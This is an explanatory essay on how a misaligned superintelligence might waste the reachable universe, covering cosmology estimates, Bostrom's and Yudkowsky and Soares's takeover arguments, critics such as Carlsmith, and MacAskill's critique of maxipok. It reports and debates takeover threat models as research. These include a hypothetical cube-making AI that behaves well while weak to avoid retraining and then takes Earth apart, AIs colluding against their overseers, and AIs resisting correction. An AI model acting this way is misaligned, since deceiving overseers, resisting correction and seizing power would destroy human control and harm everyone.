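# Superintelligence as a threat to cosmic-scale value

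## The cosmic endowment and the meaning of existential risk

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Most public argument about the dangers of building one concerns human deaths. A smaller literature, which began in philosophy, also covers the loss of what civilisation could achieve in the future. An advanced civilisation could in principle spread to other galaxies and use their matter and energy to support an enormous number of worthwhile lives, or whatever else turns out to be valuable. If a badly built superintelligence prevented that, or carried out the expansion itself for worthless ends, the loss would on this view be far greater than the deaths of everyone now alive. Nick Bostrom's short paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) is the usual starting point. It estimates how many lives the nearby universe could support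 and discusses what a utilitarian (someone who judges actions by the total well-being they produce) should do about it.

"Badly built" mostly means misaligned. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend and would reject, but it need not be malicious or malfunctioning. For example, a company might train a system to raise customer satisfaction scores and get one that skilfully raises them whether or not customers are satisfied. In a weak system, this is a nuisance that somebody notices and fixes. A superintelligence would be better than its makers at the planning, persuasion and engineering needed for any fix, so its mistaken goal could end up governing everything it controlled.

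### What the expansion of space leaves within reach

A superintelligence could at most come to control the reachable universe, which is the region that something leaving Earth now, at up to the speed of light, could ever reach. The cosmic endowment is the matter and energy in that region, considered as resources for creating value. On the standard model of cosmology, the region and its resources are finite, and Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) explains why, using little more than school mathematics.

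Space is expanding. Gravity holds the Milky Way together with the 54 other galaxies of its Local Group, but everything farther away is receding. In the standard model, the expansion is sped up by dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills empty space at constant density. The expansion approaches exponential growth, with distances doubling every 12 billion years. A light ray that leaves Earth today never stops, but it passes fewer galaxies with each billion light years it travels, because the galaxies are farther apart by the time it reaches them.

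To turn this into a distance, let a(t) be the scale of space at time t, with a = 1 today, and measure how far the ray gets on a map of the universe as it is now. In each short interval dt the ray covers c·dt of actual space, which is c·dt/a(t) on the map. The reachable radius is the sum of all those steps:

R = ∫ c dt / a(t), from now to the end of time.

This sum converges because a(t) eventually grows exponentially, which makes the steps shrink fast enough. If a(t) grew slowly enough, the sum would increase without limit. If a(t) doubled every 12 billion years from now on, the limit would be 12/ln 2, or about 17.3 billion light years. Space is now expanding somewhat faster than that eventual rate, which lowers the limit to the 16.5 billion light years that Ord calculates.

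He also calculates the sphere's radius by subtraction. Light released at the Big Bang could travel 62.9 billion light years on the map in all of time, and it has already covered 46.4 billion, which leaves 16.5 billion. The figures in *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) leave 16.7 billion, and the physicist S. Jay Olson gets the same result from slightly different measurements in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2017). The sphere contains less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can currently observe. Anything that travels more than halfway to its edge can never return or get a signal home.

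Counts of the galaxies inside it vary a good deal more than the radius does. Ord multiplies the volume by a published density of galaxies, gets 17.5 billion, and rounds to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty. Forum writing often has "about 4 billion" instead, as in the essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. That number comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, who asked how many galaxies self-replicating probes could reach. (Such a probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds and sends them onward.)

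Two choices explain most of the gap. First, Armstrong and Sandberg count only "bright" galaxies, estimating 170 billion in the observable universe, while Ord's density implies 400 billion. This accounts for a factor of a little over two. Second, Armstrong and Sandberg's probes leave at 99% of the speed of light and then coast. The expansion of space gradually slows a coasting object relative to the galaxies it passes, so the probes get only about 13.3 billion light years out. Ord assumes that a craft can keep its speed up, by continuous thrust or by stopping along the way to accelerate again. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, the shorter reach lowers the count by nearly another factor of two.

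The second choice matters far more for slower craft. At half the speed of light, Ord's method leaves about 2 billion galaxies within range, while Armstrong and Sandberg find 116 million. The figures of 4 billion and 20 billion are therefore compatible, but neither is a neutral count of what a real civilisation could settle. The total also depends on whether small, faint galaxies are counted. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) puts it at 1 to 10 billion, and somewhat more with dwarf galaxies included. Estimates of the number of stars also vary widely. Ord gives between 10²¹ and 10²³, while Arbital's reference entry *Cosmic endowment* gives about 4 × 10²⁰.

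A deeper uncertainty is how dark energy behaves. Cosmologists describe it by a number w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is −1 if dark energy is constant. According to Ord, if w is between −1 and −1/3, the expansion keeps accelerating and the reachable region stays finite. If w is above −1/3, the reachable region has no limit, and a probe with enough time could pass any number of galaxies. If w is below −1, the expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms, which limits the time available.

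When Ord wrote, measurements put w within about 10% of −1. Since then, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a very large galaxy survey, has produced evidence that dark energy changes over time. *Cosmographic Footprints of Dynamical Dark Energy* (2025) puts the strength of that evidence at 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on which other observations are combined with DESI's, and *Beyond j=1* (2026) still finds roughly 3 to 4 sigma. Physicists usually want 5 sigma before they claim a discovery. Opinion is divided. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quotes the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, Catherine Heymans, as "very convinced" that the expansion departs from the standard picture, while Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) mentions a newer result that moved part of the evidence back towards a constant.

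Confirming that dark energy changes over time would not settle how far a probe could travel. The DESI analysis assumes that w changes linearly as space expands, w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a). When *ΛCDM* (2025) extends the fitted line into the future, w rises to large positive values and dark energy in effect switches off, which would remove the limit on reach. But the data constrain the line only up to today, and w may not follow it afterwards. Schilling also raises the remote possibility of a "Big Crunch", in which the universe collapses and time becomes the constraint. The radius of 16.5 billion light years therefore depends on dark energy being constant, though nearly all of the philosophical literature still assumes that figure.

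### How many lives

Bostrom's 2003 estimate covers only the Virgo Supercluster, the local concentration of galaxies, which is much smaller than the reachable universe. He chose it because it is big enough to make his point and because a larger region is more likely to contain parts that someone else has already settled. He calculates the estimate twice, first assuming that computers could run simulated minds whose experiences are indistinguishable from ours. The second version, which he presents as more conservative, assumes ordinary biological people.

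| Step | Biological humans | Simulated minds |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the supercluster | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| What each star supports | 10¹⁰ people | 10⁴² computer operations per second |
| Needed for one mind | – | 10¹⁷ operations per second |
| Minds alive at any one time | 10²³ | 10³⁸ |
| Lives forgone per second of delay | over 10¹³ | about 10²⁹ |

The last row treats a life as lasting a century, which is about 3 billion seconds. (Strictly, the division gives 3 × 10²⁸ for simulated minds, and Bostrom rounds up.)

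The estimate multiplies its steps together, so a tenfold error in any one of them produces a tenfold error in the answer. Some steps are more certain than others. Arbital's rough figure for the brain is 100 billion neurons, with 1,000 synapses each and 100 operations per synapse per second. That comes to 10¹⁶ operations per second, which would make the simulated total ten times larger. Extending the calculation from the supercluster to Ord's whole reachable universe raises both totals by a factor of 10⁸ to 10¹⁰.

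The biological figure of ten billion people around an average star looks generous if most stars have no habitable planet, and Bostrom was later more cautious. The forum post *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment* reproduces a passage from his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that assumes only a tenth of stars have a planet that is or could be made habitable, and that each such planet has a billion inhabitants. That averages 10⁸ people per star, a hundredth of the earlier figure. He goes on to argue that artificial habitats would more than make up the difference.

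The choice between the two columns matters far more than any of this, because it changes the total by a factor of 10¹⁵. The right-hand column's figure of 10⁴² operations per second comes from an unpublished manuscript about computers built around stars, and it assumes a molecular nanotechnology that nobody has. The column also assumes that simulated minds would have experiences and that those experiences would matter. Anyone who doubts either assumption has to use the left-hand column. A commenter on the forum post adds that digital societies might not divide into individuals at all, in which case counting human-like lives may be the wrong way to measure the value of those societies.

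Bostrom replies to such worries that the exact numbers don't matter so long as they are huge. That seems right, since even the most conservative version has room for 10²³ people at once, more than ten trillion times the present population of Earth. But his argument also requires that these lives be worth living and that their value add up, so that one person's welfare does not count for less because many others are also doing well.

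### What counts as losing it

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk of such a catastrophe. Both definitions depend on the loss of future possibilities rather than the number of deaths, so human extinction and existential catastrophe can each occur without the other.

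*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a catastrophe without extinction. AIs take over but retain at least a slight regard for human welfare, so they keep humanity alive and comfortable, which takes almost none of their resources. They have reason to keep the remaining matter for themselves, since matter limits even a superintelligence in the long run. If humanity's share were one galaxy out of 4 billion, people might live well there for a very long time and still have lost nearly everything they could have had. One reader replied that the arrangement looks fragile, because AIs that valued us a little less would let us die out and AIs that valued us a little more would share power. The scenario may well be a poor forecast, but it only has to be possible to show that humanity could survive an existential catastrophe.

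Extinction without catastrophe could happen if, over several centuries, people chose one by one and without pressure to continue their lives as digital minds. Eventually the last biological human would die, and *Homo sapiens* would be extinct. But the civilisation would carry on with its memories, projects and affections intact, and go on to settle the galaxies, so it is hard to say what potential anyone would have lost. The same essay allows for this by defining the future of humanity as whatever develops out of present civilisation, with or without biological humans.

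The definitions also differ on when disempowerment by AI is a catastrophe, and much of the disagreement about AI successors starts from this difference. Bostrom's definition refers to Earth-originating intelligent life, which includes an AI built on Earth, so disempowerment is a catastrophe only if the AIs do little of value with the billions of galaxies they keep. Under Ord's definition, which refers to humanity, it is a catastrophe whatever the AIs do with them, unless "humanity" is stretched to include the AIs.

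Neither definition sets a minimum size for the loss. If humanity sets out 50 million years late, it will permanently lose about 1% of the reachable volume, but that loss is hardly drastic.

### Two losses under one name

The phrase "astronomical waste" covers two kinds of loss, one much larger than the other. The first half of Bostrom's paper is about the smaller loss, which comes from delay. Stars are burning now with nobody there to use their light, and potential lives are lost with every second that colonisation is postponed. The second half is about the larger loss, which comes from never colonising at all. Later writers often use the phrase for this second loss, or for the whole value at stake.

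Ord's figures show how much smaller the loss from delay is than the loss from failure. Each year of delay puts about three galaxies out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of the total. A delay of a million years would lose 0.02%, and a billion years about 20%. The unused starlight may matter even less than Bostrom's per-second figures suggest. Stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. A civilisation that arrived late but could exploit this would still have most of the fuel, and many of the "lost" lives would only have been postponed. Nobody knows whether the engineering is feasible. Failure, by contrast, would lose everything, or nearly everything, and no later effort could recover it. This is why Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should care more about whether settlement happens than about when.

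Settlement can also happen but go wrong. A misaligned superintelligence might launch its probes as early as possible and reach every galaxy that physics allows, wasting almost nothing by the first measure, but use them all for some purpose that nobody would endorse on reflection.

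## The case that a misaligned superintelligence would waste the reachable universe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, expect roughly this outcome if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. They make their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and a long online supplement. The supplement's *Losing the Future* describes a region of space ten thousand light years in radius, ten thousand years from now, where every star is enclosed in a Dyson shell, a structure that captures all of its light, and no being of any kind is happy about it. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that no disaster on Earth can affect more than a few billion galaxies.

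Bostrom made much of the same argument earlier, most fully in *Superintelligence* (2014). It has five steps:

1. A superintelligence gains a decisive lead, meaning an advantage in technology and strategy so large that nobody can stop it.
2. Its final goals need not be good ones, because intelligence does not bring good goals with it (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Almost any open-ended goal goes better with more matter and energy, so the AI has reason to acquire them (instrumental convergence).
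4. Nearly all matter and energy is somewhere other than Earth, so the AI expands as far as physics lets it.
5. What it builds contains little that matters, because human values have many parts and a future that lacks one of them can lose most of its worth (the fragility of value).

### A lead that nobody can close

Bostrom (2006), in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, wrote that a superintelligence might become unstoppable because of its intellectual superiority and the technologies it could develop. An AI that was better than people at AI research could also improve itself. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that such systems would tend to do so unless their designers prevented it. A small head start could therefore widen with each round of improvement. Nobody can say in advance which technologies the AI would use. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing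 Convergent Instrumental Goals*, compare this to playing a far stronger chess program, where you can predict who will win without being able to predict the next move.

However, several AIs might keep one another in check. *The polarity problem* offers a thought experiment in which each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, the chance that the winner shares those values is 10%. If twenty AIs coexist and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one shares them is about 88%. But AIs built by similar companies using similar methods would probably have the same flaws, which would lower that probability, and one ally among twenty may have little influence.

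Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, that the AIs would more likely collude. They imagine a few children who govern a city of sociopaths by playing factions against each other. The arrangement lasts only until the sociopaths notice that they could take the children's treasure and divide it. If humans were using the AIs to help build an aligned superintelligence, the misaligned AIs would lose their last chance at the universe's resources once it was built, so they would have the most reason to collude just before then. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* adds that superintelligences might converge on similar ways of making decisions, and could then predict one another much better than humans could predict any of them.

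That reply is persuasive only if all the capable AIs are misaligned and can trust one another to keep a bargain. But the cosmic argument doesn't depend on a single AI winning, because ten misaligned AIs that split the galaxies between them would leave those galaxies as empty of value as one would. Competition helps only if some competitor would use its share well, or if the rivalry leaves humans with enough power to bargain.

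### Intelligence without good goals

The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom (2012) formulated it in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that almost any degree of intelligence can in principle accompany almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means only skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. An agent could therefore be clever enough to reshape a planet and still not see covering it with paperclips as pointless. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have the memory to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

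The usual argument for the thesis starts from ordinary bargaining. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* imagines an alien who credibly offers humanity a million dollars for every paperclip it makes. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make many. In the supplement's *Orthogonality*, Yudkowsky and Soares use microscopic titanium cubes instead of paperclips. They argue that for every mind that could work out how to make cubes for payment, there is another possible mind that would act on the same calculations directly, without being paid. That second mind might predict human moral judgements better than humans do, and get full marks in an ethics exam, without those predictions affecting what it did.

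The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that a superintelligence must by definition be superb at ethical reasoning too, and would surely use this ability to question its own goal. Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that an AI would judge any new goal by the goal it already has. A paperclip maximiser that considered switching to protecting ecosystems could compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips, so it would nearly always keep its old goal. He describes an exception in which a stronger AI offers to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser changes its goal, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds otherwise. The maximiser then changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

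Häggström concedes that his argument is partly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals of this kind can exist. Such goals might be impossible if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. This objection requires all three claims, and philosophers dispute each of them.

### What training would produce

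Even if the orthogonality thesis is true, it is only a claim about which minds are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses writers on AI risk of defending that modest claim and then drawing conclusions from a much stronger one, that intelligence and motivation will have almost no relationship in practice. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares all acknowledge this limit. Yudkowsky and Soares have a separate argument for expecting bad goals. Training adjusts a system until its behaviour scores well, and many different sets of motives could produce the same behaviour. When the AI becomes more capable and its circumstances change, those motives may settle into a new pattern. Elsewhere in the supplement, they compare this to the human diet, which has changed enormously since evolution shaped our appetites.

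Critics answer that the comparison with evolution leaves out what AIs learn from. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic speaking for himself, argued in a December 2025 talk that evolution could not make our ancestors want genetic fitness directly because they had no concept of it. An AI trained on human writing probably has concepts like goodness and helpfulness from early on, and training could attach its motives to those. Quintin Pope, in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, likewise argues that human data contains many examples of people balancing many goals, which an AI could learn from. A contributor to the thread *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* notes that people care a little about what cows want, though cows are powerless, and don't kill them for arbitrarily trivial reasons. Perhaps AIs would treat us similarly.

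Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training on human data helps, but not by enough. In the supplement's answer about human training data, they compare it to asking monkeys at typewriters for one act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare, which improves the odds astronomically but leaves them hopeless. They also distinguish predicting people from resembling them. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, they write that an actress who learned to predict every drunk in a particular bar would not become drunk, and that drunkenness would make her worse at the job. *Human Values Are Contingent* adds that human empathy probably arose because our ancestors could use their own brains as a shortcut for modeling other people, whose brains were very similar. An AI has no such brain to start from.

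These analogies don't settle much. The actress analogy shows that a system can predict a character without taking it on. But developers then train their systems to behave consistently as one helpful character, and it's unclear whether this changes the systems' motives or only their behaviour. Carlsmith finds it plausible that AIs will have alien motives, but he complains that some people treat every strange behaviour as evidence for this and ignore the cases in which alignment has been easy. Evidence from present systems bears on the question more directly than any comparison with evolution.

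### Why almost any goal calls for more matter

If an AI with a decisive lead ends up with an unintended goal, we can predict a good deal about its behaviour without knowing what the goal is. In Bostrom's formulation, the instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims improve the chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. An agent has a reason to survive because it can then keep working towards its goal. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal, since the changed agent would work for something else. And it has a reason to acquire matter and energy, which help with nearly any goal. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", but Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an inner urge, whereas people file tax returns because they have good reason to, not because they have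 a drive to do so.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a simple version of the claim about resources. Their model divides the universe into n regions and gives the agent a total score with one term for each region:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

where sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent has a pool of resources to spend on actions in any region, and it chooses the feasible plan with the highest U. Now take a region to which the agent is indifferent, so that the region's term is the same whatever happens there. People might hope to live in such a region undisturbed. But suppose that some series of actions there would need only spare resources, return them all, and yield something extra, much as a solar panel eventually repays the energy that went into making it. Adding those actions to the plan cannot lower U, because the region's own term stays constant and every other region still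 receives what the plan had allotted to it. If the extra resources allow any better action elsewhere, U rises and the agent takes them.

So an AI's indifference would not protect us. In the same model, the agent trades with its neighbours only while trade brings in more than force would. The region humans occupy is safe only if the agent's goal gives some weight to that region's state, and perhaps not even then. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the mathematics is easy, so the result is only as reliable as its assumptions. The model assumes an agent that compares every feasible plan and picks the best. Carlsmith likewise says that the argument applies to AIs that pursue long-term outcomes tenaciously and creatively, and an AI with short-term or limited aims might not behave this way. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the extreme case of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources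 as possible.

A more realistic hope is that an AI's goals will be satiable, in the way that a diver wants enough oxygen but doesn't stockpile it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* that a single insatiable preference among thousands is enough to defeat this hope, because all the remaining resources will go towards it. Even an AI that only wanted a certain car to be red could always use more energy to check the colour and to guard against anyone repainting it. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* is more optimistic about the near term. It suggests that developers might keep some misaligned AIs cooperative by giving them things they want that take few resources to provide, but that this probably wouldn't work once the AIs are vastly more powerful than humanity.

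The reply about the red car depends on the assumption that an AI will act on any gain in certainty, however tiny, if the resources are available. An AI that settled for "good enough" would ignore such tiny gains. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a superintelligence would settle in this way, but the reply does not show that such an AI is impossible or even especially unlikely.

### An example with titanium cubes

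Suppose an AI's only final goal is to make as many microscopic titanium cubes as possible. While the AI is weak, it has reason to behave well, because its developers might otherwise retrain it and fewer cubes would be made. It loses that reason once it has a decisive lead. It does not hate people, but they could try to switch it off or build a rival superintelligence, and they live on its nearest supply of titanium. It takes Earth apart for cubes, factories and launch equipment, and nobody survives.

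By standard estimates of its composition, the Sun contains about one Earth mass of titanium, over a thousand times as much as Earth does, and it is the nearest large source of power. The AI builds a Dyson shell around it and uses the energy to extract material and launch self-replicating probes. Some of these go to Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. The trip takes a negligible fraction of the Sun's output and gives the AI access to hundreds of billions of stars. Each probe has the same goal, since a probe with a different one would make fewer cubes, and on arrival it repeats the process and sends more probes onward. If travel between galaxies is feasible at all, the AI has no reason under this goal to stop before the edge of the reachable universe.

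A misaligned superintelligence's goals would probably be messier than a single simple aim. Bostrom thought in 2012 that a goal like counting grains of sand would be easier to build into an AI than human values, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect today's methods to produce a complicated mix of strange preferences. An AI with such a mix would fill the galaxies with different things, and if its preferences were varied enough, some of the results might be worth having.

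### Why a few good values may not be enough

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* gives the fragility of value as a reason to doubt that a little care would help much. It describes a superintelligence that shares every human value except the liking for novelty, so it works out the best possible day and repeats it for ever. The example illustrates what strong optimisation does to anything the optimiser doesn't value. It isn't a forecast, since engineers who could instil every other value could presumably instil that one too. A slightly careless person with most of our values still leaves room for the rest, but an AI able to get exactly what it wants may leave none. A little regard for people could also combine badly with the AI's other preferences. The AI might keep humans but edit them to suit its taste, as conservationists might edit the parasites out of nature if they could.

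A future shaped by a misaligned superintelligence could lack conscious experience. Yudkowsky and Soares say their guess is that a superintelligence would not need consciousness to think efficiently, so consciousness would be widespread only if the AI wanted it to be. They put the chance that it would care about consciousness at significantly less than 50%, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences lower still. Those odds leave real room for an AI's own future to have value. They call their own values broad and cosmopolitan in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, and their complaint is not that the future would lack humans.

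How fragile value looks also depends on one's theory of value. Yudkowsky and Soares say that galaxies tiled with the smallest brains able to feel maximum pleasure would be a tragedy compared with what could have been. A hedonistic utilitarian, who thinks that only pleasure and suffering matter, might call that outcome close to ideal. In a passage of *Superintelligence* that Häggström quotes, Bostrom suggests a compromise that would use nearly everything to produce such pleasure but keep one galaxy, say the Milky Way, for people and animals.

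Carlsmith accepts much of this argument but disputes its relevance. He agrees that it would be very hard to build a trustworthy "dictator of the universe", and he would not feel much better about a human in that role. But AI companies are mostly trying to build assistants that follow instructions safely and let people correct them, a property researchers call corrigibility. An AI with odd values might still be corrigible. Image classifiers make strange mistakes on some pictures, and an AI could likewise behave strangely in some situations without seizing power in the ones that matter. He knows of no argument that corrigibility is fragile in the way that value supposedly is.

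Yudkowsky and Soares think that corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, matters more in practice than perfect values. But they think it impairs an AI's ability to pursue its goals, and so would be hard to maintain as the AI grew more capable. Instrumental convergence gives this some support, because being corrected usually gets in the way of a goal, and Carlsmith calls this the core difficulty. Still, some training method might be able to overcome a tendency to resist correction. The fragility of value makes takeover by a misaligned AI much worse, but doesn't show that it is inevitable.

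### Why an asteroid would leave more behind

An asteroid could also kill everyone, and on Ord's definition of existential catastrophe the loss would be just as complete. But the asteroid would leave the Sun shining and the galaxies unused. Another intelligent species might evolve on Earth and eventually settle those galaxies. Even if that took 50 million years, nearly all the galaxies within reach today would still be reachable. Any civilisations elsewhere could also use the galaxies humanity never got to.

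The cube-making AI removes these possibilities too. It has already used up Earth, so nothing can evolve there again, and it has reason to stop rivals from arising anywhere it goes. The supplement mentions an AI gathering matter to build defences against aliens who might arrive millions of years later.

Olson's model assumes that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it, because self-replicating probes could fill a galaxy in less time than they need to reach the next one. Suppose a civilisation 3 billion light years away launches its own probes as soon as it sees the first sign of expansion from Earth, and both sides travel at 90% of the speed of light. Under Olson's formulas, the latecomer would get about 6% of the volume that it could otherwise have settled. He adds that accidents with carelessly designed superintelligence could be among the largest observable phenomena in the universe.

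The contrast with the asteroid is weaker if intelligent life hardly ever evolves, since the galaxies might then stay empty in either case. It is also weaker if the AI's wants are limited. An AI that wanted only one solar system might kill everyone on Earth and still leave nearly all of the cosmic endowment to whoever came next, unless it decided that it would be safest with no neighbours.

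## The case that most value can be lost even if humanity survives

Humanity could avoid extinction, keep control of AI and settle every galaxy it can reach, yet still fill those galaxies with things of little value. This could happen because nobody worked out what was worth making, or because a few people chose for everyone else. The philosopher William MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, thinks that improving such futures is about as important as preventing extinction and AI takeover. He and Guive Assadi make the case most directly in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), where they argue against a rule proposed by Bostrom.

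### The maxipok rule

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom wrote that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". He later proposed maxipok, a rule of thumb for anyone acting out of impartial concern: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule treats all OK outcomes the same, so a future that achieves 90% of humanity's potential counts as much as one that achieves all of it.

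MacAskill and Assadi use a little algebra to separate what the rule counts from what it ignores. Let b be a baseline action, such as wasting the money one could have spent, and let x be the action under consideration. P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. If a catastrophe is worth zero, the action has an expected value of P_x·K_x and the baseline has P_b·K_b. The difference between them splits into two parts:

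gain = (P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b).

The first part, the existential impact, comes from making catastrophe less likely, and it is the only part Maxipok covers. The second, the trajectory impact, comes from making the future better if no catastrophe happens.

In the main example, advanced bioweapons enable small terrorist groups to kill everyone, and countries could respond by forming a strong world government. This would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, lowering the value of civilisation at all future times by 5%. If bioterrorism is the only danger, then P_b = 0.99, P_x = 1 and K_x = 0.95K_b. The existential impact is +0.01K_b and the trajectory impact is −0.05K_b, for a net change of −0.04K_b. Under Maxipok, countries should form the world government anyway. To break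 even, it would have to remove a 5% risk of extinction.

The trajectory term matters more the further an average surviving future falls short of the best one. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) illustrates this with figures close to his own views: an 80% chance of surviving this century, and a future worth 10% of the best feasible one if we survive. He counts AI takeover as not surviving. Eliminating the risk of not surviving would add 2% of the best feasible value (20% × 10%). Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (80% × 90%), which is 36 times as much. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

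These figures compare the sizes of two problems, not the results of working on them. MacAskill regards this as the best argument against his view, since it's unclear how anyone would predictably improve the far future. He therefore claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

To explain how a surviving future could be worth as little as 10% of the best possible one, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, his co-author on two of the *Better Futures* essays, model its value as a product of many factors, each between 0 and 1. Ten factors at 80% each leave about 11% of the best possible value, and two hundred leave about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that such a product can never be negative, although the future could easily contain more bad than good. The result also depends heavily on the number of factors, which nobody knows how to count.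 The model shows how a future in which most things go right could still be worth little, but it doesn't establish the 10% figure.

### Are futures either very good or nearly worthless?

Trajectory impact would hardly matter if almost every possible future were either close to the best or close to worthless. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios divide sharply into these two groups. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. In their precise version, the likely values of the future form two clusters, one near zero and one very high, and nothing we do can put the future anywhere else. If so, the best we could do is make the high cluster more likely, as maxipok recommends. MacAskill and Assadi consider three arguments for Dichotomy.

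The first objection is that good societies keep improving. Bostrom suggested that "many sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal track". On this view, a society good enough to reach 1% of the possible value would go on to reach 90%. MacAskill and Assadi answer that an immortal dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear that they would change his mind.

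A more careful version of the argument relies on wealth. Suppose a person's satisfaction is f(x) + g(y), where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on moral causes. Each extra unit she spends on herself adds less satisfaction than the last, while each unit she spends on moral causes adds the same amount. If, for example, f(x) = ln x and g(y) = y/1,000, she spends her first thousand units on herself and everything after that on moral causes. With a budget of a billion units, she spends 99.9999% of it on moral causes, even though she cares about them only weakly. If most people are like this, a very rich civilisation will devote nearly all its resources to moral causes.

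But some selfish wants don't fade as people get richer, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies as a hobby. People may also be wrong about what is good. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a civilisation that spends its wealth on endless temples to its favoured god.

Widespread agreement on values like health, prosperity and freedom may not prevent such errors. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that these things are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them while disagreeing about what they are for. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only the satisfaction of desires both want to cure malaria today. With the technology to redesign minds, the first might create beings in uniform bliss who hardly want anything, and the second would see little point in them. Superintelligent advisers could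 correct people's factual and logical mistakes, but people who start from slightly different intuitions might still reach different conclusions, and could move further apart the more they reflect.

The second argument for Dichotomy is that value has a ceiling, and a fairly low one. In symbols,

V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ),

where vᵢ is the wellbeing of person i and f always rises but levels off towards a maximum. Many people's intuitions fit this. Imagine a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free, on an Earth restored to a natural paradise. Few of us would accept a 99.9% risk of painless extinction for a 0.1% chance of something even better. If that society is already near the ceiling, then most futures without a catastrophe may be near it too.

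MacAskill and Assadi reply that a ceiling on value supports Dichotomy only if it is low enough for most surviving futures to approach it, yet high enough that the present world doesn't. The view also makes the value of helping someone today depend on how well ancient societies and distant aliens have fared, because their wellbeing is part of the total. If that total is already huge, anything humanity does will change it only slightly. Over such a small range, value changes almost linearly with the total, so someone who believes in the ceiling would act much like someone who thinks value has none.

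They also doubt that there is a limit to how bad a future can be. A hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. If one happy solar system is nearly as good as a future can get, then filling all 10²² or so reachable star systems with suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best possible future is good. Anyone who gave this outcome a probability above 1 in 10²² would have to conclude that human survival is bad in expectation. The probability may be very low, because beings who could end their own lives would mostly not stay in such a hell, but someone might create them as a threat and deny them that choice. The calculation also faces the general objections to basing decisions on minuscule probabilities. Still, a low limit on goodness without a matching limit on badness does not support maxipok, because the worst futures would differ hugely in how bad they are.

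The third argument is that one use of matter, which MacAskill and Assadi call valorium, may be vastly better than almost everything else a civilisation is likely to make. Any future without valorium would then be worth almost nothing compared with one that produced it. This argument requires neither a ceiling on value nor moral agreement. It does require the likely good uses that fall well short of the best to average less than a thousandth of the best ones' value. It isn't enough for most *possible* arrangements of matter to be worthless, because a civilisation might still reliably make the valuable ones, just as General Motors reliably makes cars even though most possible arrangements of metal aren't cars.

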